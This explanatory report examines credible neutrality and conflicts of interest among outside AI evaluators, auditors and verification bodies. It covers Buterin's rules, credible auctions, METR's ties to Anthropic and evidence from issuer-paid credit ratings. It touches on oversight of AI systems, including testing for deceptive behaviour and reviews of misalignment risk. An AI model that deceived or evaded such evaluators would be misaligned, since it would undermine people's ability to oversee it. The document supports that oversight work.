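# Credible Neutrality in AI Evaluation and Oversight Institutions

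## What credible neutrality is and why AI evaluators need it

A procedure is credibly neutral when people who distrust each other, and who may distrust whoever runs it, can see from its design that it treats them all fairly. The coin toss before a football match is an example, because both captains can watch the coin and neither has to trust the referee. The idea developed around auctions, voting and digital currencies. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because outside bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities, rank them against each other and check whether their developers keep their safety promises. The developers are rivals, and governments, customers and the public have their own reasons to doubt what any developer reports, so a finding does little to settle disputes if only one side believes it.

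### Who evaluates, and who relies on the result

The field's terms overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. It reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a stated amount of training computation. It defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims, ending in an assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Several kinds of organisation do this work or control who may do it.

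| Body | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Tests an AI system or a developer's safety practices from outside and reports what it finds | METR, a US nonprofit; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
| Benchmark maintainer | Writes, keeps and scores a fixed test or public leaderboard | ARC Prize, which keeps a series of reasoning tests |
| Auditor | Checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard | The auditors who must examine large developers in Illinois every year from 2028 |
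| Independent verification organization (IVO) | Assesses AI systems against set criteria under a public licence or designation | Up to five bodies in a pilot that Connecticut enacted in May 2026 |
| Licensing body | Decides who may act as an IVO | California's Government Operations Agency, under a law of September 2026 |

One organisation can appear in more than one row. METR tests models, but it has also reviewed the risk reports that the developer Anthropic writes about itself, which is closer to auditing.

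Developers change their models in response to findings. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Legislators have also started to write laws that use findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess the largest developers every six months. California's scheme is looser because it lets bodies qualify as IVOs but doesn't require developers to hire one.

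Buyers, investors and insurers rely on findings from checks they cannot carry out themselves. Brundage and colleagues add an argument from adverse selection. When outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same safety claims at lower cost, and the market rewards it. Public trust is harder to gauge. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, in which 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the concept. Most people have not yet encountered an IVO, however, and a bad design could lose that goodwill. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

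This reliance is delicate because most people who use a finding cannot check the evidence behind it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The arrangement is sensible, but the public still cannot see all the grounds for those conclusions. It can examine how the evaluator is set up, which is the concern of credible neutrality.

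### From mechanism to credible neutrality

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out the idea in January 2020 in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*. Buterin starts with mechanisms, which combine an algorithm with incentives to turn inputs from several people into a decision they care about. A good mechanism gives those people reason to take part honestly. In an auction, the inputs are bids, and the output is a winner and a price. In an AI evaluation, the inputs are models, documents and test answers, the output is a score or a warning, and the incentives are what a company gains or loses by the result. An evaluation differs from an election, which has no right answer apart from the votes. It can treat everyone fairly and still be wrong about a fact, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

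A mechanism is neutral if it does not discriminate for or against specific people. Buterin acknowledges that neutrality is never total. Ethereum at the time paid new coins to "miners", whose computers secured the network, which favoured anyone with cheap electricity. Similarly, a benchmark of programming problems favours a company that has specialised in code. These biases matter less than a rule that names its beneficiary.

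Credibility is a further demand. Participants must be able to see that the mechanism is fair, and must also be able to see that the others can see it, because nobody wants to rely on an arrangement that the rest may abandon tomorrow. A developer has more reason to live with a poor score if it expects its rivals to live with theirs. Buterin gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

1. Write no specific people or outcomes into it. A rule that anyone who mines a block gets two coins passes. A grant of 1,000 coins to Bob, because he has written a lot of good code, fails, even if Bob deserves the money.
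2. Publish the rules, and let the public verify that the operator follows them.
3. Keep it simple. With fifty interacting parameters a designer can probably find settings that yield any result they want. With one or two, there is little room to hide a favour.
4. Do not change it too often. A designer who writes a rule years ahead cannot know whom it will help. Each revision gives the designer a fresh chance to help friends, with up-to-date knowledge of where they stand.

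A leaderboard that lists every model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly follows the first rule, but one that lists the developers its panel considers responsible does not, even if the panel has good judgment.

### What an undetectable cheat is worth

Akbarpour and Li (2020) formalized a related idea the same year in *Credible Auctions*. They ask when an auctioneer who has promised to follow certain rules will actually want to. Their auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules only through "safe" deviations, in which everything each bidder sees is consistent with the auctioneer having followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation leaves the auctioneer better off than following the rules.

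In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Its attraction is that bidders can simply bid what the object is worth to them, since a bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose the two bids are 100 and 60, so the winner should pay 60. Only the auctioneer has seen both bids, and she tells the winner that the other one was 99. He pays 99, and she collects 39 more than she should. Nothing looks wrong to him, because he would have paid the same if a rival really had bid 99. The loser bid 60, lost and paid nothing, as he expected. The auction is not credible because the auctioneer can profit from cheating without either bidder noticing. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to something very similar, charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

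In symbols, let *o*ᵢ(*S*, *θ*) be what bidder *i* observes when the auctioneer plays strategy *S* and the bidders' private values are *θ*, and let *S*\* be the strategy of following the rules. A deviation *S*′ is safe if, for every bidder *i* and every *θ*, there are some values *θ̂*₋ᵢ for the other bidders such that

*o*ᵢ(*S*′, *θ*) = *o*ᵢ(*S*\*, (*θ*ᵢ, *θ̂*₋ᵢ)).

The mechanism is credible if no safe *S*′ gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than *S*\*. For the winner in the example, *θ̂*₋ᵢ is the imaginary bid of 99.

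Other formats close the gap, but each has a drawback. In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so any overcharge is obvious, but bidders must guess how far below their true value to bid. An ascending auction is also credible, because an auctioneer who invents bids risks driving the real bidder out, but it takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, a revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can have any two of these three properties, but not all three: a single sealed round, no need for bidders to strategise, and credibility.

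Their definition is narrower than Buterin's. It covers whether the operator will follow the announced rules, not whether those rules are fair, so an auction that openly settled every tie in Bob's favour could still pass. But it does not require openness. The bids stay private, and the operator follows the rules because cheating is unprofitable.

Akbarpour and Li note that their auctioneer could be any mediator who runs a mechanism, and the keeper of a secret test is such a mediator. Suppose a benchmark maintainer holds 200 private questions. Company A's model answers 140 correctly and company B's answers 136, so A leads by 70 percent to 68. After seeing the answers, the maintainer discards as faulty ten questions that A's model got right and B's got wrong. A now has 130 out of 190, or 68.4 percent, and B has 136, or 71.6 percent, so B leads even though both scores are calculated correctly.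 Each company sees its own score and rank, which are the same as they would be if the ten questions really had been faulty.

Some maintainers admit to this problem. Staff of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, used private questions to rank eleven outside systems, including several competitors' products. They conceded in *IBIB* (2026) that a private corpus is "unfalsifiable by the reader". Nothing suggests that they cheated, but a reader cannot rule it out.

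A designer can make deviations detectable or ensure that the operator gains nothing from them. A maintainer with no money, access or friendships riding on the order of A and B has little reason to look for ten convenient questions to drop. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of value distributions, standard cryptographic tools and a second round of messages can make deviations detectable enough for an auction to be truthful, revenue-maximising and credible at once. A benchmark maintainer could similarly publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, answer key and scoring code before testing anyone. An inspector could later check whether ten questions had been removed, but the fingerprint would not show whether B had been exposed to the questions beforehand.

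### Neutral, independent, and seen to be either

Neutrality differs from independence, though people often use the words interchangeably. Independence depends on whether a party with a stake in the result controls the evaluator or supplies something it cannot do without. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count the suppliers of computing power and model access among those parties, so an evaluator may be free to publish and still depend on resources that someone else can withdraw. Neutrality concerns conduct, and Kalkar and colleagues take it to mean approaching the work without a preferred finding. Evaluators may hold strong views about AI, as long as those views do not determine the result in advance.

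The appearance of neutrality is a separate matter, and financial regulators have thought about it longest. *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, sets two goals for auditor independence: objective audits, and investors' confidence that audits are objective. The goals overlap but are not identical, because outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly. The SEC therefore disqualifies auditors who are biased, and also those whom a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would judge incapable of impartiality. Buterin sets a harder test, because he wants neutrality to be plain even to a relatively uneducated observer exposed to hostile propaganda. An AI evaluator with a long and careful conflict-of-interest policy might pass the SEC's test but fail Buterin's.

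Each quality can occur alone. Imagine a developer's own testing team that runs the same tests on its employer's model and on rivals' models, and reports honestly when its employer loses. The team is neutral, but it is not independent, and few outsiders would take its word. Much AI evaluation still happens inside companies in this way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) includes the same objection to companies' published self-evaluations, which may be sophisticated and frank while the evaluator and the evaluated remain one entity. (The paper promotes an outside method of its own, so it has an interest in the point.)

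Suppose a research group has its own computers and takes no industry money, but its head is convinced that one company is reckless and picks whichever tests that company's model fails. The group also keeps its donors' names private. It is independent but not neutral, and outsiders have no good reason to believe it is neutral. Cutting financial ties doesn't solve either problem. Kalkar and colleagues suggest disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts of interest, but they concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

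Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents a case to show how an evaluator can appear neutral without being so. Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He worries that he would lose the job and future invitations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman uses the case to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, arguing that its employment check misses pending job offers. AEF-1 does call for recusal when an immediate family member holds equity in the evaluated company, so the job offer and the fear of losing access are more telling than the family ties.

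The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators they admit, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. An outsider could check most of these conditions. But Brundage and colleagues observe that an evaluator on a fixed fee may still believe that future work depends on a favorable report. SEC staff describe the same problem among auditors in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022). They criticize firms that treat the list of banned relationships as the whole rule, and insist that complying with the list is necessary but not sufficient.

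### Where the four rules fit evaluators badly

Buterin wrote with currencies, markets and voting in mind, and his rules are harder to apply to AI evaluators. Openness is the clearest example. If a benchmark's maintainer publishes its questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores stop measuring ability. *Benchmarking Is Broken*, a 2025 position paper, lists this contamination among the main weaknesses of current benchmarks. In biosecurity, the answer key may itself be dangerous. Buterin's rule allows private inputs if the public can verify the execution. An evaluator can therefore publish its procedure, scoring method and grounds for discarding a question, and withhold only the questions, but it still needs an outsider to confirm that it followed the procedure.

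Simple evaluation rules leave little room for expert judgement. A fixed checklist is easy to inspect, but a company can meet it in form and leave serious risks unexamined, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to choose their methods and to widen their inquiry as they find problems. In Buterin's terms, each of those choices is another parameter, and so another place to hide favouritism. No approach fully resolves this conflict. The best available compromise is to record how experts use their judgement, so that readers, who still have to trust it, can see where it was applied. Kalkar and colleagues would have an evaluator record its plan before testing, document and justify every change, and report the planned tests separately from any exploratory work.

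Models also change too fast for a mechanism that rarely changes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count showing that leading developers average about two months between releases, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A test that never changes becomes too easy, or its questions leak. But whoever revises it knows which companies are strong at what, and Buterin wanted to keep that knowledge from rule-makers. An evaluator can reduce this conflict by keeping the revision procedure fixed while the questions change. It can announce in advance when it will add new questions and who will write them, and refuse to alter anything between seeing a model's answers and publishing its score.

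Even the ban on writing in outcomes has to be relaxed somewhat, because a safety evaluator must define what counts as dangerous, and any definition will suit some developers better than others. The evaluator can at least fix the definition before it knows whose model will fail. Kalkar and colleagues go further and would have lawmakers choose which risks matter, so that the body applying the criteria does not also select them.

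Buterin did not expect mechanisms to be perfectly neutral, and he warned against insisting on it. A credibly neutral mechanism can still be terrible. A test of how many words a model prints per second treats every developer alike, and anyone can rerun it, but it doesn't measure safety. When an important problem has no fully neutral solution, Buterin would accept an imperfect mechanism for a time, as long as the damage is limited by having its powers expire unless renewed and letting participants leave easily. For an AI evaluator, that could mean a licence with an expiry date and a second evaluator that governments and buyers can use instead.

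## Listing every stake that could influence an evaluator

The first step in designing or judging an evaluator is to list what it, its staff and its funders could gain or lose from a finding. Fees are the obvious stake, but an evaluator that refuses them may still need access to a company's models, hire the company's former staff or rely on a donor who owns its shares. Some of these ties are harmless and some are unavoidable, so a long list doesn't prove that an evaluator is biased. The list helps designers decide which ties to cut and readers judge how far to trust a finding.

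### Why honest evaluators need a list

Most evaluators will sincerely answer no when asked whether a tie affects their judgement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such answers deserve scepticism. They wrote after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to act as an independent check. Their theory of "moral seduction" holds that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and that most professionals never notice. They go on believing that their decisions are justified and that outsiders exaggerate the problem. The theory treats deliberate fraud as the exception.

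In 2000 the NASDAQ index fell 41 percent, yet 99 percent of brokerage analysts' stock recommendations stayed at "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. The recommendations cannot show whether the analysts believed their own advice, so experiments are useful here.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which more than a hundred working auditors read five ambiguous accounting cases and judged whether each company had followed US accounting rules. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for a different firm that did business with it. Auditors who imagined the company as their client were about 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts, although no real client or fee was involved. Martin,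 summarising the article, adds that very little ambiguity is enough to produce a biased judgement.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examines whether people know they are slanting their answers. It compares participants' public statements with their private judgements, including some they had clear incentives to make objectively. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, and the two were consistent, so participants apparently believed what they said.

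These experiments don't measure how years of friendship or a large donation affect an AI evaluator, but the ambiguity is present in AI too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. An inventory should therefore record facts that others can check, such as who paid whom and who worked where, and leave out the evaluator's opinion of its own objectivity.

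### Fees, access and shares

**Fees.** Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, charges AI companies market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, and Apollo recuses staff who have financial interests in a company. A fee's influence depends less on its size than on its share of the evaluator's income. A $500,000 contract is half the budget of a group that spends $1 million a year, but a tiny fraction of the income of Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small, which leaves them exposed to this kind of dependence.

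Evaluators have a stake in **repeat business**, because a company that dislikes a finding may decline the next evaluation. This pressure can affect evaluators even when companies don't pay them. METR was unusually frank about it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), writing that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader who commented on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

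**Free compute and model access.** METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days and supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. An evaluator in this position depends on the company for both facts and tools, and the inventory should record both.

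**Equity.** Anthropic already requires that its outside evaluators hold none of its shares. It is easier to miss a developer's stake in an evaluator, or a stake involving a rival. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI announced as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the stake, a competitor of OpenAI partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators, which could give the evaluator an incentive to judge OpenAI too harshly. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, would require disclosure of the stake but would not forbid the arrangement on that basis alone. American heart-disease specialists have stricter procedures for ties to rivals. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join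 the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

### Jobs, offices and friendships

Developers of frontier models want to hire the same people who can find flaws in those models. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR, which she founded, must compete directly with AI companies for staff. It is therefore hard to stop people from moving between evaluators and developers, and banning such moves would leave evaluators with fewer people who understand the systems.

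AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time. Bak-Coleman lists cases that this question misses:

- One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in late 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer on simultaneous employment was still, accurately, "No".
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.
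- A consultant to OpenAI, credited as a contributor to the safety document for its GPT-4o model, later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for the nonprofit Transluce.

Bak-Coleman found the first case through METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. Scientific journals handle the problem by counting interests from a fixed period. *PNAS*, for example, uses the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

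A look-back period doesn't cover what people do afterward. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks, describes its role in *Support us* as informing the public without pushing an agenda. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work throughout the economy. The move doesn't show that they had slanted anything at Epoch AI, but it gave readers a new reason to re-examine work they had taken as disinterested. An evaluator can ask staff about offers and business plans before each project, and it should reopen the record when someone leaves for the industry.

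Ties outside work are harder to list. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace and company equipment in its own offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sharing a building helps evaluators learn things but makes harsh findings more awkward to deliver.

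Specific thresholds work better than asking people whether they are "close". *Request for Feedback* contains a conflict policy drafted by the Long Term Future Fund, a charity fund. Under the draft, a fund member would have to step aside from decisions about a current romantic partner, or a former one if the relationship ended less than a year before. Evaluators could set similar thresholds for housemates, relatives and former managers. These details need not all be public, but somebody outside the team should see them.

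### Who funds the evaluators

Replacing company fees with donations introduces the donor's interests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

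A donor's investments and opinions may conflict. A donor who owns shares in an AI developer could lose money from a damaging report but still welcome it as a warning if they think AI may destroy humanity. An inventory should therefore record each interest separately and not assume that they cancel out.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the broadest picture of this funding. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how they tested it. It traces each of the 519 evaluations cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The companies' own teams produced 68 percent of the evaluations. Other organisations produced the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

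Multiple developers use the same outside evaluators, and in some cases a developer also funds an evaluator it relies on. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators. The paper finds that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss ties. System cards also leave out tests that developers choose not to cite, so a critical test published by an outside group could be missing from the 519. The count treats a week of light testing and a months-long investigation as one evaluation each. The 68 percent is therefore a better measure of what developers choose to report than of how much outside scrutiny exists.

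### Shared beliefs and the monoculture problem

Evaluators also have to decide which risks deserve a test. Many of the best-known evaluators came out of the AI safety community, a social circle formed around the fear that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a member who shares the fear of extinction, names Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as the community's most notable evaluators. It argues that their work has nevertheless ended up helping AI companies.

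Such a community has good reasons to study catastrophic risks, and for years few others did. But a body that looks mainly for loss of control may say little about discrimination in hiring or harm to vulnerable users. Kalkar and colleagues observe that recent American laws and bills also concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and they warn of "industry and ideological capture". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly warns of an evaluator "monoculture" and of outside assessment that neglects the harms that affect people most.

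Evaluators with similar training, funders and methods risk all missing the same thing, much as a disease that kills one plant can destroy a whole field of the same variety. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If they share one blind spot that accounts for every miss, the chance stays at 20 percent, and a government that hires all three is no more likely to catch the ability than if it had hired one.

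The funding map makes this worry plausible but doesn't prove it, because organisations that share a donor may still use different methods and disagree. A better check is to compare what they test, what they leave out and how often they reach different conclusions. If they never disagree, the designer should look for an evaluator with a different background, even one with less experience of frontier models.

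### METR as a worked case

METR has one of the stricter funding policies among AI evaluators. It says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from individual and foundation donations, and its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept model access and "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

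METR also tests for conflicts of interest by having staff write down every potential conflict on a project and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good question, but METR answers it about itself, and the research on moral seduction gives reason to doubt that anyone can judge their own conflicts reliably.

The sharpest attack on METR's independence came in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. The essay argues that:

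- METR's social ties would probably force it to recuse itself if it had to meet the standard for accountants.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Free tokens are valuable, so refusing cash does not make METR financially independent.
- Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Gyges also traces donations to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always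 meant the money to reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof. METR's public list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, although it ends with "many others".

These points differ in strength. METR would need some tokens to test a model under any arrangement, so the real benefit is the tokens it uses for its other research and engineering. Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing "non-profit salaries", but METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries that compete with those at top AI companies, though base salary excludes shares, which can be worth far more. The social ties and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement are harder to answer. METR itself discloses the ties, but "strong" could mean anything from friendship to marriage, and an outsider cannot tell whether the people concerned worked on a given assessment.

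The best reply comes from METR's published work. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes report that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a view Anthropic did not share. METR can evidently disagree with Anthropic in public. These reviews don't settle whether it would publish a finding that prevented a major Anthropic release, which is a harder test.

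METR's defenders can also say that it never asked to be a bank supervisor. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and said it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight". Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing gets ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She wrote in a personal capacity, nine days after Gyges.

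This defence answers the charge that METR misrepresents itself, but it concedes much of Gyges's case about power. METR is a well-informed source of evidence, and its cash funding is unusually free of conflicts, but it still depends on the companies' cooperation. A government should use METR's findings but not make METR the only check. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR should accept, since a credible outside review would help it whatever its motives.

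### An inventory to fill in

Each pairing of an evaluator and an evaluated company needs its own copy, because a tie that is irrelevant to one company may matter a great deal to its rival. Someone outside the evaluation team should check the answers. Every entry should be dated and should note whether the tie would tend to soften or harden a finding, with "unknown" written where the facts are missing. Some facts will be missing. For example, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its confidentiality rules can cover funding and relationships with AI companies. The third column gives a partial example.

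| Stake | What to record | METR and Anthropic, late 2026 | Your evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Payments from the company or its rivals, as a share of income | None | |
| Repeat business | Who can refuse the next evaluation, and what followed the last critical finding | Anthropic can end the arrangement | |
| Compute and access | Free model use, equipment and data, and any use beyond the evaluation | Free tokens, also used for research and engineering | |
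| Equity | Shares held by staff, their households and funders; shares that any AI company holds in the evaluator | Anthropic bars evaluators from holding its shares; donors' holdings unknown | |
| Jobs | Employment and consulting in the past four years; current offers, talks and business plans | One evaluator in job talks | |
| Offices and friendships | Shared workplaces and homes, relatives, partners and former managers | Six staff in Anthropic's offices; social ties to AI company staff | |
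| Funders | Large donors, the original source of their money, and their public views on AI | Mostly foundations and individuals; $10 million through RAND | |
| Beliefs | Risks the evaluator tests, risks it leaves out, and critics it has consulted | Main focus on loss of control; critics consulted unknown | |

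## What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

For more than fifty years, credit rating agencies have charged the companies they rate, and economists have measured how the fees affected the ratings. This evidence is relevant to AI because several American schemes would copy the arrangement. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them.

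### How borrowers came to pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default (miss a payment it owes) and how much its lenders would then recover. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale from AAA down to D, and Moody's uses similar letters. Grades of BBB− and above are called "investment grade", and lower grades are called "speculative" or "junk". The issuer, the company selling a bond, wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply, while someone deciding whether to buy the bond wants an accurate rating.

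John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909. No regulation relied on them, and public information could explain most of them. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors then demanded a higher return on it.

Agencies at first sold their ratings to investors, which worked only as long as subscribers kept the information to themselves. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats economist Lawrence White's observation that the agencies stopped charging users at about the time cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Anyone could now see a rating for free, but the issuer had become the customer. In early 2008, S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths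 of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed on most deals, so the fee on a $500 million bond could reach $212,500.

Regulation then made ratings hard to avoid. In 1975 the SEC created a category of nationally recognised agencies, and legislators and regulators wrote those agencies' ratings into their rules. Many pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers must set aside more capital against bonds with lower grades. An issuer could legally do without a rating, but it would lose many of the largest buyers. Bernstein and colleagues note that under such rules a rating could move prices even if it contained no information, because it determines who may buy.

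### What the fee did to S&P's ratings

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to isolate the effect of charging issuers. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, to control for differences between borrowers and for economic changes that affected both agencies. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

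The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this had a modest effect, cutting the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points and saving $51,000 a year in 1974 money, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The higher ratings may have been right if S&P had been too harsh before, but correcting that harshness alone should have raised ratings more evenly.

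Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer may want the high returns of a risky bond but need well-rated bonds to satisfy its regulator, so it may welcome an inflated rating as much as the issuer does.

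A rating agency's ownership can also affect its ratings. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 percent of it over the following decade. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody’s?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies important to those two investors more favourably than S&P did. This tie would have existed even if someone other than the issuers had paid for the ratings.

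### What a third agency did

Policymakers often proposed more competition, on the theory that a careless agency would lose business to a careful one. Becker and Milbourn tested this theory using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than its two rivals, S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and truck transport. This variation let them examine whether S&P and Moody's rated differently in industries where Fitch's share had grown most, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and nationwide changes from year to year.

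They found that the older agencies' ratings went up as Fitch's share grew. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one company in five was rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Controlling for each company's finances lowers the estimate to one in nine. Ratings also predicted bond prices and defaults less well. In one version of the test, companies with speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

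Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that default was not harder to predict there. Fitch's growth also did not track borrowing or profits. The obvious rival explanations for the decline therefore fit the data badly, though this does not prove that competition caused it.

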